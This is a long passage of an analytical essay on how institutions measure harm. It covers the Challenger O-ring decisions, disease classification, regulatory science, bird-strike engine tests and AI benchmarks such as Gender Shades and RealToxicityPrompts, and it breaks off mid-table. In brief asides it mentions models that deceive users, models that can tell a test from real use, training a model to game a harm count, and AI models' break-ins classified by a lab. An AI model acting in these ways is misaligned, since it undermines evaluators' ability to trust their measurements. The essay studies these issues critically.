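| June 1985 | A first ring in the joint at a booster's nozzle had burned through, and the second was eroded | Impose a formal constraint on launches, then waive it for each flight |

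Engineers supported these decisions with calculations. In 1984 they estimated that erosion could not exceed 0.090 inch, just under the 0.095 inch that the test ring had survived, and they treated the difference as a safety margin. The ring that burned through in 1985 had lost 0.171 inch. They traced that failure to a ring that had never sealed properly, treated it as a separate fault, and kept their general argument.

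On the evening before the launch, with a freezing night forecast, Thiokol's engineers advised NASA to wait until the rings were at least 53°F. NASA's review system required engineering data to support such claims. The engineer Roger Boisjoly had seen blackened grease between the rings after the cold flight of 1985, but he later testified that he could not quantify his concern and knew only that cold was "away from goodness". NASA managers pointed out that gas had also leaked on a flight at 75°F. After a private discussion, Thiokol's managers withdrew the advice. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* summarizes that the engineers did not have enough data to persuade NASA.

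Requiring numbers was usually a good rule because it kept people from launching on a hunch. But that night, an engineer's worry counted for little without numbers to support it, even though the numbers used to justify flying came from warmer launches.

Better numbers were within reach. Engineers had recovered boosters from 23 earlier flights. On seven of those flights they had found O-ring damage in the field joints, which connect a booster's segments and include the joint that failed on Challenger. The count leaves out damage in the nozzle joints, such as the burn-through of 1985. All four launches with the rings below 65°F were among the seven. If temperature made no difference, the chance of that would be

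$$\frac{7}{23}\times\frac{6}{22}\times\frac{5}{21}\times\frac{4}{20}\approx 0.004$$

or about 1 in 250. The calculation flatters the engineers a little, because investigators chose the 65-degree line after the accident and the flights also differed in other ways, such as the pressure used in leak tests. But the engineers' charts that evening concentrated on flights with damage and so hid how many warm flights had none. Thiokol also had a bench test from 1985 in which a squeezed O-ring at 50°F had not sprung back after ten minutes. The danger was measurable, then, and somebody had measured part of it. What the engineers lacked was the time to assemble the case, since they had only a few hours.

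Critics have disputed Vaughan's explanation more than her facts. Charles Perrow, a sociologist who studies accidents, objected that she emphasized culture when she should have emphasized power, since managers pressed the engineers that evening and managers reversed the engineers' advice. Vaughan does not deny the pressure, but argues that it had shaped what everyone considered normal long before that night. Her view is plausible but hard to distinguish from Perrow's on the evidence of one launch.

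Hindsight is a more serious problem. Vaughan points out in her later chapter *System Effects* that engineers found anomalies on many parts after every mission, so O-ring erosion did not stand out then as it does now. That defends the engineers, but it also weakens the concept of normalized deviance. NASA must have accepted many anomalies that never hurt anyone, and nobody applies the term to those decisions. To show that normalizing deviance makes accidents more likely, a researcher would have to follow all the accepted anomalies, including the harmless ones.

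In 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on its return because foam had struck its wing at launch. Foam strikes were another kind of damage that NASA had come to accept. The accident board found the same pattern as in 1986, but Vaughan had helped write its chapter on the subject, so its finding does not independently confirm hers.

### What a category makes countable

Eden and Vaughan describe specialists who argued over evidence. Bowker and Star's *Sorting Things Out* (1999) examines the lists of codes that clerks and nurses fill in every day. Like Douglas, Bowker and Star argue that people soon take such categories for granted.

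Their largest case is the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), which governments use to record why people die. It descends from a list that the French statistician Jacques Bertillon presented in 1893. A doctor writes the chain of causes on a death certificate, and a coder applies fixed rules to select one underlying cause. If a woman with diabetes dies because she can't afford insulin, the coder records diabetes. The statistics omit the price of insulin, so a health minister who reads them will see the disease but not the lack of money.

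The ICD also divides some harms more finely than others. Its ninth revision had a separate code for falls from playground equipment but a single code for bites by all venomous snakes and lizards. A city official could use the data on falls to argue for softer playground surfaces, but the data on bites would tell a rural clinic almost nothing about which antivenom to stock. Bowker and Star attribute such differences to the needs of the people who compiled the list, many of them statisticians and doctors in industrial countries.

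Nurses had the opposite problem, because their work was hardly counted at all. Hospitals often included it in the price of the room. In response, a group at the University of Iowa published the Nursing Interventions Classification in 1992, with 336 entries. Each has a name, a definition and a list of activities. The entries cover not only physical care such as tube feeding but also humor and spiritual support.

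With a code, a nurse can show an insurer that calming a frightened patient is part of treatment, and a researcher can compare how often it happens on two wards. But a manager can use the same code to ask how many minutes it took and whether someone cheaper could do it. A nurse who knows the hospital counts jokes may tell one to a patient who wants silence. Bowker and Star describe a trade-off among making work comparable, making it visible and leaving nurses in control of it. The Iowa group could have left a task vague to protect the nurse's judgment, but the task might then have dropped out of the budget again.

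There are good arguments for coarse categories. Every extra code takes training and time, and coders disagree more often as the distinctions get finer. A village health worker who cannot identify the snake gains nothing from twelve snake codes. Bowker and Star accept that no list can serve everybody, so the practical question is whose needs its compilers considered before settling on a compromise.

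Their evidence is weaker on how much a missing category matters, because they chose a few rich cases and did not measure how attention or spending changed when a code appeared. The history of AIDS suggests that people can discover a harm without a category if it happens to show up in some other record. American death statistics had no code for HIV infection until 1987, but federal health officials noticed the epidemic in 1981 from doctors' case reports and a run of requests for pentamidine, a drug for a rare pneumonia. Adding a code lets officials count deaths in the same way across states and years.

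### Predictions for an AI lab

None of the three books is about AI, so what follows is inference.

Eden's account predicts that a lab will keep improving the tests its specialists know how to build, and that its staff will describe other failures as too variable to score. A lab full of security engineers would refine its tests for malicious use and call emotional harm unpredictable. If it then hired and funded psychologists, they should produce a workable measure within a few years. If they kept failing despite good funding, the difficulty of measuring emotional harm would be the better explanation. Eden would not expect a good measure alone to change launch decisions. As CISAC's *Underestimating nuclear weapons' effects can cause tragic repetition of past errors* summarizes her argument, an organization has to build knowledge into its procedures, which in a lab would mean a written threshold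 for release.

Vaughan's account concerns failures that a lab already measures, and it predicts that the accepted rate will rise gradually because reviewers compare each model with the last one they approved. Suppose a lab considers 1 deceptive answer in 1,000 too many, then ships a model at 1.2 because the difference is small, and later ships others at 1.5 and 1.9 for the same reason. No single decision looks reckless, but the rate has nearly doubled. Researchers could look for this pattern in old launch records if the test stayed the same. Vaughan would also expect labs to give favorable scores more weight than testers' unease, as OpenAI did in 2025.

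If Bowker and Star are right, staff will file an unfamiliar failure under the nearest existing heading. Adding a heading for it should immediately raise the number of recorded cases, even if the model has not changed. Moving an incident to another heading should change who investigates it, which is one reason to look closely at how Anthropic classified its models' break-ins in 2026. The nurses' experience suggests that counting also carries a risk. Once a lab counts "unsupportive replies", its developers can lower the count by training a model to add a sympathetic sentence to every answer, even if users are no better off.

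## 1987–2012: Regulatory science and the making of official numbers

NASA and the Air Force could mostly decide for themselves what evidence was good enough, but a regulator has to defend its evidence in public, and often in court, against the companies it regulates. Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and law, studied how American agencies do this in *The Fifth Branch* (1990), a book about their outside scientific advisers. Her work and later research on official measurement help explain how a harm that many people report can stay out of the official record.

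### Science with a deadline

Regulatory science is science that people produce or judge in order to support official decisions. According to Nerlich (2014), Jasanoff was calling it "policy-relevant science" in 1987 and changed the label for the 1990 book. Jasanoff's *Procedural Choices in Regulatory Science* (1993) contrasts it with the research science of universities:

| | Regulatory science | Research science |
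|---|---|---|
| Aim | Truths relevant to policy | Original and significant truths |
| Product | Studies and analyses, often unpublished | Published papers |
| Time allowed | Legal timetables, political pressure | Open-ended |
| Choices | Accept or reject the evidence | Accept it, reject it or wait for more |
| Answerable to | Congress, courts and the media | Other scientists |
| Standard of proof | Approved protocols and legal tests | Methods that peers accept, statistical significance |

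A university toxicologist who is 80 percent sure that a chemical causes tumors will run another study, but an official who must decide by June under a legal test of "more likely than not" already has enough evidence to act. Waiting would leave the chemical on sale in the meantime. In 1976 a federal appeals court told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that it was not limited to "95% certainties".

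Jasanoff warns that real science seldom fits neatly into either category, regulatory or research. Pre-release testing at an AI lab is mostly regulatory science, since evaluators work to a launch date, leave many results unpublished and have to support a decision on whether to release the model. Unlike EPA's scientists, they work for the company whose product they are judging.

### The Alar case

Alar was the trade name of daminozide, a growth regulator that farmers used on apples, partly to make them redder. Bela Toth of the University of Nebraska had found tumors in mice and hamsters exposed to Alar or its breakdown product UDMH. In 1985 EPA sent auditors to Toth's laboratory. *The True Story of Alar, Part 2*, from an environmentalist newsletter, reports that the auditors criticized some of the laboratory's practices but thought the basic finding could be supported. EPA then announced that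 it was preparing to ban Alar on food crops.

The law required EPA to take the proposal to a Scientific Advisory Panel of outside experts, who heard the case in a single day. Uniroyal, which made Alar, attacked the animal studies one by one. One study of UDMH, for example, had no untreated group kept at the same time for comparison. The panel concluded that Toth's studies "do give rise to concern" but that the available data were unsuitable for calculating the size of the risk.

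EPA backed down in January 1986 and asked Uniroyal to run more studies, according to the Los Angeles Times' *It's About Apples, and Growers' Attempt to Make Them Redder* (1986). Environmental groups sued to force a ban and lost on procedural grounds. Uniroyal's own tests then apparently confirmed that daminozide caused cancer in animals. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, published an alarming estimate of the risk that relied partly on studies the panel had rejected, and shoppers turned against treated apples. In November 1989, EPA announced in *Daminozide (Alar) Pesticide Canceled for Food Uses* that it would grant Uniroyal's request to end all food uses.

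The panel had judged whether the studies were good enough to calculate a risk, and EPA used that judgment to decide whether to act. But an official could reasonably have thought that Alar probably causes some cancer, at an unknown rate, and that redder apples don't justify the risk. EPA retreated in the same month that NASA launched Challenger, and both agencies treated the lack of a number as a reason to carry on. Engineers at NASA's contractor, Morton Thiokol, had been worried about the cold before the launch but could not quantify their concern.

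Jasanoff blames the courtroom format, in which the agency and the company argued before scientists who acted as judges. She prefers the way the Food and Drug Administration handled sulfites, preservatives that had caused fatal allergic reactions. A panel of experts first recommended warning labels. After a public meeting with consumer groups, industry and scientists, it instead advised banning sulfites on some foods, such as fresh produce in salad bars. The partial ban met no serious opposition, which is evidence that negotiation produces decisions people accept. But people can also accept a wrong decision, and four cases (she also discusses ozone and the sweetener aspartame) are too few to show that the format made the difference.

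### Moving the line between science and policy

In 1972, EPA wrote down seven principles for identifying chemicals that cause cancer and used them against the pesticide DDT. The list had grown to 17 by 1975, and by 1985 the White House science office had its own list of 31 (Jasanoff, 1992, *Science, Politics, and the Renegotiation of Expertise at EPA*). EPA explained its reasoning to protect itself in court, but each assumption it spelled out gave critics something new to attack.

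When the pesticide maker Velsicol asked for the National Academy of Sciences to review the principles, EPA stressed that they were policy, but in the same dispute it asked the judge to accept them as facts. They were partly policy and partly fact. Laboratories give mice large doses because a small dose might cause one tumor in 100,000 animals, which is too many to test. Someone then has to choose a formula for estimating the risk to people at low doses. Biology narrows the choice, but choosing a cautious formula also means deciding that it is worse to miss a carcinogen than to restrict a harmless chemical.

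Whether a question is labeled science or policy determines who gets to decide it. EPA once argued that the meaning of "adverse health effect" was a policy question, which let it avoid a panel of scientists who disliked its proposed ozone standard. It was sued and widely criticized. In the next review, it let the scientists discuss the definition, and they came to support its approach. Jasanoff concludes in *Expertise and Regulatory Science* that advisers and officials create the boundary between science and policy in the course of giving advice.

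An AI lab's launch threshold also combines measurement with judgment. Evaluators can measure how much a model helps a novice with a dangerous task, but they can't determine from that measurement how much help is too much. Lawmakers in the EU and California now settle another part of the question by listing the risks that developers must assess.

### Why officials prefer numbers

In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter argued that officials turn to strict quantitative rules when outsiders don't trust their judgment. In *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity* (1996), he calls quantification "a technology of distance". Strangers can't rely on each other's experience the way members of a close group can, so they want a procedure that they can check and that leaves an official little room to favor friends.

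Porter's main example is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams and levees. Early in the twentieth century, Congress usually accepted the Corps's figures on its authority alone. A 1936 law required the benefits of any flood-control project to exceed its costs, and spending grew. Electricity companies that opposed public power and railroads that opposed canals sent representatives to hearings to question the Corps's sampling, freight forecasts and interest rates.

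A dispute with another federal agency did more damage. Both the Corps and the Bureau of Reclamation, which built irrigation dams, wanted to dam the Kings River in California. Under a presidential directive, the project would go to the Corps if flood control would bring more benefit and to the Bureau if irrigation would. Each agency calculated the benefits by its own method, and their results contradicted each other. The fight lasted more than a decade. Officials afterward worked toward uniform methods and hired economists to apply them, which left the agencies less independent.

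A simpler explanation is that engineers count because counting helps them choose between dams. Porter accepts that people often have good scientific reasons to use statistics. The Corps was already counting before its rivals attacked it, but standard rules came afterward. This timing supports Porter's account of why the rules became so strict.

Porter's argument also helps explain why OpenAI gave good test scores more weight than its testers' sense that GPT-4o felt "off". A tester's hunch persuades colleagues who know the tester's record, but an executive, board member or journalist can compare two scores without knowing anyone involved.

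### Unlike harms on one scale

Commensuration means turning different things into quantities on one scale so that people can compare them. The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Mitchell Stevens argued in 1998 that it is a form of power, because whoever designs the scale decides which differences matter. Some people respond by insisting that a thing has no equivalent. The Yavapai of Arizona, whom Espeland had studied, refused to accept that money could replace the land a proposed dam would flood.

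Suppose that an agency can fix only one of two invented hazards and ranks them by years of healthy life lost. A solvent kills two people a year, each of whom would have lived another 30 years. Bad air in a group of offices gives 2,000 workers a headache on 100 days a year. The agency decides that a day with a headache costs a tenth of a healthy day:

$$\text{solvent: } 2\times 30 = 60 \text{ years}$$

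$$\text{offices: } \frac{2000\times 100\times 0.1}{365}\approx 55 \text{ years}$$

The agency fixes the solvent. If it had weighted a headache day at 0.12 instead of 0.1, the offices would have scored 66 and ranked first, with no change in the air or in anyone's health. The totals also leave out that the dead can't recover, that the same workers suffer repeatedly, and that one group may have known about the danger and agreed to it.

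The agency still has to choose somehow. Without a scale, it might ignore the headaches because nobody dies of them. A published weight of 0.1 at least gives the office workers a specific number to dispute.

In 1987, EPA had 75 of its senior staff rank 31 environmental problems. It later asked its Science Advisory Board to check the result. The board's ecologists sorted problems into high, medium and low risk, but its health experts would only identify areas where the risk might be relatively high. Their joint report said that subjective values "always will—and should" influence such rankings. Jasanoff observes that people nevertheless saw the report as a scientific reassessment of EPA's priorities, largely because an independent scientific body had written it.

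The argument that a lab should rank risks by expected deaths has the same problem. A lab can compare an epidemic with a cyberattack on a hospital this way, but a family estrangement counts as zero unless someone gives it a weight.

### Illness that the tests did not find

The invented agency knew that the air was causing the headaches. Murphy's *Sick Building Syndrome and the Problem of Uncertainty* (2006) describes real offices where nobody could establish this. Workers, most of them women, reported headaches, rashes and immune problems and blamed toxic air, but federal investigators could find no chemical cause. Sick building syndrome did not exist as a diagnosis before 1980. By the 1990s it was among the most investigated health complaints in American workplaces.

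The accepted tests suited factories, where a worker might breathe a lot of one chemical and develop a known illness. Office air contained small amounts of many chemicals from carpet, ink, adhesives and solvents. An investigator could find each one below its limit and report that the building was fine. Workers who surveyed their colleagues found other evidence, such as a cluster of similar complaints on one floor. Murphy traces how each tradition, from ventilation engineering to feminist activism, made exposures easier or harder to perceive. Scientists at EPA tried to have their own headquarters recognized as a sick building.

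An air test can come back clean even when the air is harmful, if the instruments and limits are wrong for an office. A cluster of headaches doesn't show that chemicals caused them, because stress, poor lighting or expecting to feel ill could produce the same complaints. A better test would change the ventilation on some floors without telling the workers which, then compare symptoms. Murphy's history explains why the two sides had such different evidence, but it doesn't settle which was right.

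An AI safety test that grades one reply at a time could similarly miss harm that comes from hundreds of replies, none of which breaks a rule.

### Research that nobody did

Undone science is research that affected groups want but that institutions leave unfunded or unfinished. Sometimes those groups can name the missing study. *Undone Science* (Frickel, Gibbon, Hess and colleagues, 2010) describes several cases, including one of people who live beside refineries and chemical plants.

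These residents suspected that sudden releases of gas were making them ill. Regulators usually sampled the air for 24 hours every sixth day, and Louisiana's standards applied to averages over eight hours or a year. From the mid-1990s, residents sampled the air when it seemed worst, using cheap devices called buckets that collect air over a few minutes. In 2001, activists reported that a sample taken near a refinery in New Sarpy, Louisiana, contained benzene at 29 times the legal limit.

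A state official objected that nobody can compare a few minutes of air with a standard written as an average. The official was right about the arithmetic. Suppose that benzene stays at half an annual limit all year, except during 20 one-hour releases at 29 times the limit. The average for the year's 8,760 hours is

$$\frac{8740\times 0.5 + 20\times 29}{8760}\approx 0.57$$

times the limit, so the plant complies easily. Sampling one day in six would also miss most of the releases. But the standard can't show whether short peaks make people ill, which was what the residents wanted to know. Shell later began an extensive monitoring program in the nearby town of Norco, but it too concentrated on long-term averages.

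Averages in AI testing can also hide whether harm is concentrated among a few people. For example, the overall rate at which GPT-5.4 encouraged unhealthy emotional reliance doesn't show whether those replies were spread across millions of users or went to a few people day after day.

Frickel and colleagues also show that the way an institution defines a task can make a research gap look like a technical limit. In the 1990s Greenpeace and a US–Canadian advisory commission wanted governments to treat chlorinated chemicals as a class and phase out most uses. Industry insisted on judging each substance separately. There were thousands, too many to test one by one, so most remained unregulated. A treaty signed in 2001 restricted 12 persistent pollutants. All were chlorinated, but negotiators had chosen each on its own record. Testing the whole class at once would have been easier, though banning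 it would also have removed some useful and harmless products. Similarly, a failure that an AI lab considers too hard to measure might be easier to measure under a broader or narrower definition.

Not every gap exists because powerful institutions ignored the public. At a British breast cancer charity, many supporters campaigned and raised money but thought it inappropriate for nonscientists to direct research, and environmental causes of the disease received little attention. The concept also has a weakness, because a group can want research that isn't worth doing. Showing that a study is undone doesn't show that it should have taken priority over the studies scientists did instead.

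### Birds and jet engines

Even a test of the right danger predicts what happens in real use only if the test resembles that use in the ways that matter. The sociologist Trevor Pinch argued that people have to agree on this resemblance, because the test can't establish it. Donald MacKenzie's *Inventing Accuracy* (1990) describes a dispute over the accuracy of American nuclear missiles. The military tested them by firing west from California over the Pacific, but in a war they would fly north over the Arctic. Nobody could check their accuracy on the northern route without starting a war, and critics doubted that accuracy on the western route proved it.

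Birds pose a more ordinary problem. Aircraft engines sometimes suck them in, so the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) makes manufacturers fire dead birds from a compressed-air cannon into a running engine. Downer (2009), in *Epistemological Chicken*, describes three tests:

| Birds | To pass |
|---|---|
| One of 4 pounds (8 for very large engines) | The engine must not catch fire or throw blade fragments through its housing, and the operator must be able to shut it down |
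| Eight of 1.5 pounds, in quick succession | As above, and the engine must keep at least 75 percent of its output and run for five minutes |
| Sixteen of 3 ounces | The same as for the 1.5-pound birds |

Engineers have to interpret the rules, even though the rules look clear. An engine may pass despite seeming to fail if two birds hit the same fan blade, which the FAA considers unrepresentative. An engine may also fail a test it seemed to pass because the birds missed the right spot.

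Critics also question how closely the test resembles flight. The FAA prefers freshly killed birds because frozen ones may contain ice. It specifies the birds' weight but not their species, although engineers have found that small differences in density can change the damage. After an engine was wrecked in 2004, an airline spokesperson explained that a cormorant is "chunkier, meatier and has more bones" than a more watery bird. The test uses sixteen small birds to represent a flock, but one airliner left 430 dead starlings on a runway in Dallas. The tests include no flocks of large birds. In January 2009 an airliner came down in the Hudson River, apparently after hitting birds, and everyone aboard survived.

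The cannon fires birds at 200 knots, roughly the speed of an aircraft taking off or landing. Critics also want that raised to 250, the usual speed limit at low altitude. The FAA replies that the slower bird puts more stress on the critical part of the blade. The pilots' association calls that an unproven assumption, and Downer found that pursuing the argument leads to assumptions that neither side can test.

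AI models, unlike engines, can often tell a test from real use. This is a problem for evaluators, but it also lets them partly measure how closely a test resembles real use, as Williams and colleagues did. The FAA and the pilots could only argue about the resemblance. Even when a model can't tell a simulation from real use, the two may still differ in ways that affect the harm.

### What partial tests have achieved

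Defenders of standard tests can reply that flying is extremely safe. Downer agrees, and adds that engines routinely swallow birds with little effect. No efficient engine could survive every flock of geese, and passengers wouldn't pay for one designed to. A test that leaves out the geese but stops manufacturers from selling fragile engines is well worth having. Fixed tests also let engineers compare designs, which they couldn't do if each company chose which birds to test with.

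There is good evidence that standards make officials easier to challenge. The refinery residents had their samples analyzed by the same federal method that regulators used, and an EPA laboratory had checked the bucket's quality, so officials couldn't blame the readings on the device. In 2006, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Air Quality Standards and Sound Science*, EPA's panel of scientific advisers unanimously told its administrator that new air standards lacked the "adequate margin of safety" that the law requires. They could say so because the law stated a requirement and the standards were public. Regulation by trusted insiders gives critics less to challenge. Issues in Science and Technology's *In Numbers We Trust*, a review of Porter's book, contrasts American practice with Britain's closed and informal style. It says that British complacency during the "mad cow"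 epidemic included failing to build a database of affected cattle and herds.

It is harder to say how much of the safety comes from the tests, because nobody has flown a fleet of untested engines for comparison. Downer's later book, *Rational Accidents* (2024), argues that the usual picture of jetliner reliability hides the practices that produce it, and that other industries would struggle to copy them. Much of that reliability comes from flying similar designs for decades and correcting them after accidents. This experience also helps with the bird tests, since the FAA can compare their results with what happens to engines in service. AI labs have much less such experience, because they may replace a model within months and its successor can fail in different ways.

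## 2009–2022: Benchmark scores and toxicity scores become the standard tests

AI researchers in the 2010s already had a common way to test their systems, though no regulator had told them how to do it. They used the benchmark, a score on a fixed set of examples. American defense officials had promoted benchmarks in the 1980s to find out what their research money was buying. ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs first presented in 2009, helped make benchmarks the normal way to judge work in the field. When researchers later began to measure social harms, they mostly used benchmarks for that too.

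### From speech contests to ImageNet

In *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, Koch and Peterson (2024) trace this way of judging research to the failure of an older one. For decades the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, gave large grants to a few famous scientists and asked for little in return. In the 1980s some of its program managers could not follow the technical work, so they judged it by how confidently a speaker presented it and how the other grantees reacted. Funding collapsed late in the decade, after many ambitious systems had failed.

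In 1985 a DARPA manager named Allen Sears proposed a speech recognition contest. Each team's program would transcribe recordings it had never processed before, the most accurate program would win the grant, and everyone would share their methods. At the first contest, in 1987, Carnegie Mellon University entered a system of hand-written rules. The company BBN entered the kind of statistical model that linguists had dismissed as "dumb engineering". The statistical model won narrowly that year and easily the next year against more teams.

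The score was crude because it counted a wrong "the" as much as a wrong place name. But it settled an argument that theorists could not, and the result went against the prejudice of the leading experts. In this case a benchmark broadened the field, and criticism of benchmarks for narrowing it should account for such cases.

Contests soon spread to computer vision. According to Princeton Engineering, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li built ImageNet by taking the noun categories of WordNet, a database of English words, and trying to find about a thousand pictures for each. Crowd workers labeled the images. In the 2012 ImageNet contest, a neural network called AlexNet beat every rival by more than 10 percentage points. Its design resembled that of a 1989 network, but graphics chips let its makers train 60 million adjustable parameters instead of 10,000. Research on neural networks then grew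 very quickly, while work on competing methods stayed flat.

Benchmarks suited almost everyone with power over a research career. Funding officials could see what a grant had achieved without understanding the method. Reviewers could check a new paper against one row of a table, and leading conferences came close to requiring a record score. Universities and companies used acceptance at those conferences to judge whom to hire, so the safest plan for a young researcher was to improve the best existing model slightly. Companies with plenty of data and computers could do this most reliably. A scientist at Apple told Koch and Peterson that adding data and computation at least guaranteed some improvement, whereas nobody could predict an intellectual breakthrough.

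Papers also reported other qualities less often, even ones that were easy to measure. Early machine learning papers often plotted accuracy against the number of training examples, so readers could see which method learned from less data. Later papers mostly replaced these curves with tables of accuracy alone.

Koch and Peterson call the result a monoculture. A rival explanation is that neural networks became dominant because they worked better. A later version of their article, *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, partly combines the two explanations. It argues that benchmarks rewarded accuracy, at which large networks excelled, and that the networks were so opaque that researchers had trouble judging them in any other way. Moritz Hardt of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems accepts the ethical case against benchmarks but argues that they have undeniably driven progress.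 Orr and Kang (2024), in *AI as a Sport*, object that people often build benchmark datasets through arbitrary processes that don't capture the task the datasets are meant to measure.

ImageNet has no single successor. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) counted 231 benchmarks that 11 developers highlighted in 139 model releases during 2025. Of these benchmarks, 63.2 percent appeared in only one developer's releases, and 38.5 percent appeared in only one release. When each company chooses its own tests for a press release, buyers have much less to compare than the DARPA contest gave them. However, the count covers only the benchmarks that companies highlighted, not every benchmark they ran.

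### The values in leading papers

The qualities that machine learning papers present as good reflect the field's habits. *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues, 2021) examined 100 of the most cited papers from two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. It annotated more than 3,500 sentences from their abstracts, introductions, discussions and conclusions, marking every quality that a sentence treated as desirable, and identified 59 values.

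| Value | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Performance | 96% |
| Generalization (working on new data or tasks) | 89% |
| Building on past work | 88% |
| Quantitative evidence | 85% |
| Efficiency | 84% |
| Novelty | 77% |
| Autonomy, justice or respect for persons | 0% |

Of the 100 papers, 15 explained how the work met a need in society, and 68 mentioned no such need. One paper discussed a possible harm, and another mentioned that harm was possible. The other 98 did neither, including some on identifying people in images and on swapping faces in video.

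The coding required judgment, and two readers of the same paper agreed only moderately on which values it contained (a kappa of 0.45, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). They agreed better on whether it discussed harm (0.79), and a few errors would barely change a count of 98 out of 100. A more serious objection is that some papers, such as a proof about an algorithm's running time, may have no harms worth discussing. The sample also ends in 2019, the year before NeurIPS began asking authors for a broader impact statement.

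Birhane and colleagues warn that keyword searches find only the obvious values. *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025) reports word-list classifiers that scored fairly well on ten values, between 0.71 and 0.88, where 1 is perfect. Researchers could use such tools to check a much larger and less selective sample, but only for values that someone has already listed.

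The share of papers with an author at a big technology company rose from 13 to 47 percent over the decade, and the share with any tie to these companies, including funding, rose from 21 to 66 percent. But professional habit explains the lack of attention to harm better than corporate incentives do. Only two papers in the whole sample mentioned harm, so nearly all the papers from 2008 and 2009 must have left it out, even though most of them had no tie to big technology companies.

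The papers also measured performance the same way, as the share of correct answers, with every example counting equally. A system can score very high on this measure while failing a small group badly.

### Gender Shades

In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini of MIT and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft Research, tested commercial software that labels a photographed face as male or female. They first examined two existing benchmarks and found that people with lighter skin made up 79.6 percent of one and 86.2 percent of the other. So they built their own benchmark from official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist classified each person's skin on a six-point scale, and the researchers counted the upper three types as darker.

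In the spring of 2017 they ran the photographs through products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. The percentages of people each product mislabeled were:

| Product | Everyone | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Face++ | 10.0 | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| IBM | 12.1 | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 |

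A product's overall error depends on who is in the photographs. Darker women made up 21.3 percent of the new benchmark, darker men 25.0, lighter women 23.3 and lighter men 30.3. Weighting Microsoft's four error rates by these shares gives

$$0.213(20.8)+0.250(6.0)+0.233(1.7)+0.303(0.0)\approx 6.3$$

IJB-A, a US government benchmark and one of the two they had examined, was 4.4 percent darker women and 59.4 percent lighter men. With its mix of people and the same error rates, the total would have been

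$$0.044(20.8)+0.160(6.0)+0.202(1.7)+0.594(0.0)\approx 2.2$$

A customer would then have heard of a product that was right almost 98 percent of the time, although it still mislabeled one darker woman in five. (The calculation assumes that the error rates carry over, and IJB-A's less formal photographs would probably have raised them.)

Buolamwini and Gebru tested whether photo quality explained the gap, since the pictures from European parliaments were generally sharper. They looked at South Africa's parliament alone, where the photographs were good and the members varied in skin type. Microsoft's product made no mistakes there on men or lighter women, but it mislabeled 23.8 percent of darker women.

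Microsoft, Face++ and IBM received the results in December 2017, two months before the public did, and all three released new versions within about seven months. When the test was repeated in August 2018, the gap in error rates between the best- and worst-served groups had shrunk from 20.8 percentage points to 1.5 at Microsoft, from 33.7 to 3.6 at Face++ and from 34.4 to 16.7 at IBM. Amazon, which the first audit had not covered, mislabeled 31.4 percent of darker women. The contrast suggests that public naming made a difference, although nobody had tested Amazon's product earlier to see whether it was also improving.

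The error rate for darker-skinned women was 3.5 percent in IBM's own test of its new version and 17.0 percent in the outside test. IBM had counted only the answers its software gave with at least 99 percent confidence.

### Harms that did not fit a test set

A gap in error rates is easy to publish and fix. An outsider can buy access to the product and send it the same photographs as everyone else. Each company gets a number, and the error rate for the best-served group shows what is achievable. The company's engineers can collect more varied photographs and retrain the software, which also improves the product. At all three companies, the total error fell along with the gap.

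Koch and Peterson report that Mechanical Turk, the online marketplace where ImageNet's makers found workers to label images, let researchers pay less than the minimum wage. An hourly wage is a simple number, but an auditor needs payment records or interviews to find it and can't learn it by testing the finished product on photographs. Retraining the model won't change what the workers were paid, and paying people more costs money without raising any benchmark score.

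Misuse by a client is even harder to measure. If a police force uses face recognition to identify people at a protest, the developer may not know, its contract may forbid it to tell anyone, and greater accuracy can make the harm worse. Buolamwini and Gebru noted that police face recognition networks in the United States covered at least 117 million people, but stated that their study did not address consent or redress.

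Political pressure could still lead companies to act on misuse that no benchmark measured. In June 2020, during protests against police violence, IBM left the face recognition market, Amazon paused police use of its product for a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell to police until there was a federal law. Repairing the measured harm also created a consent problem that the benchmark did not record. To make its data more varied, IBM collected faces from photographs on Flickr, whose users had never agreed to be in a face recognition dataset.

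Larger government tests have since replaced the parliamentary photographs. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology reported on 189 face recognition algorithms. When deciding whether two photographs showed the same person, many algorithms wrongly matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white faces. Fixing the labeling of men and women had evidently not removed racial disparities in face matching.

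### Toxicity becomes a number

Language models raised different concerns. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue almost any text, and withheld the full version because people might use it to produce fake news, impersonate others or write spam. It released the model in four sizes, from 124 million parameters in February to 1.5 billion in November, while it and outside partners studied the risks. When it released the full version, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

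Critics called the delay a publicity stunt, and supporters called it a useful rehearsal for more dangerous models. OpenAI had no pass-or-fail test for deciding whether to release the model. Labs now use dangerous-capability evaluations for much of that decision. In the meantime, researchers developed a standard test for toxicity, which people could find in the text itself.

For *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) collected 100,000 sentences from web pages linked on Reddit and cut each one in half. A model received each first half as a prompt and continued it 25 times, writing up to 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) each time. An existing program, Perspective API, then scored each continuation from 0 to 1, which the researchers interpreted as the probability that it was toxic.

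They reported two measures. Expected maximum toxicity takes the worst continuation for each prompt and averages those worst scores. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one continuation scores 0.5 or more. An invented example with three prompts and four continuations each shows how they work:

| Prompt | Scores | Worst score | Any at 0.5 or above? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10, 0.20, 0.10, 0.70 | 0.70 | Yes |
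| B | 0.05, 0.30, 0.10, 0.40 | 0.40 | No |
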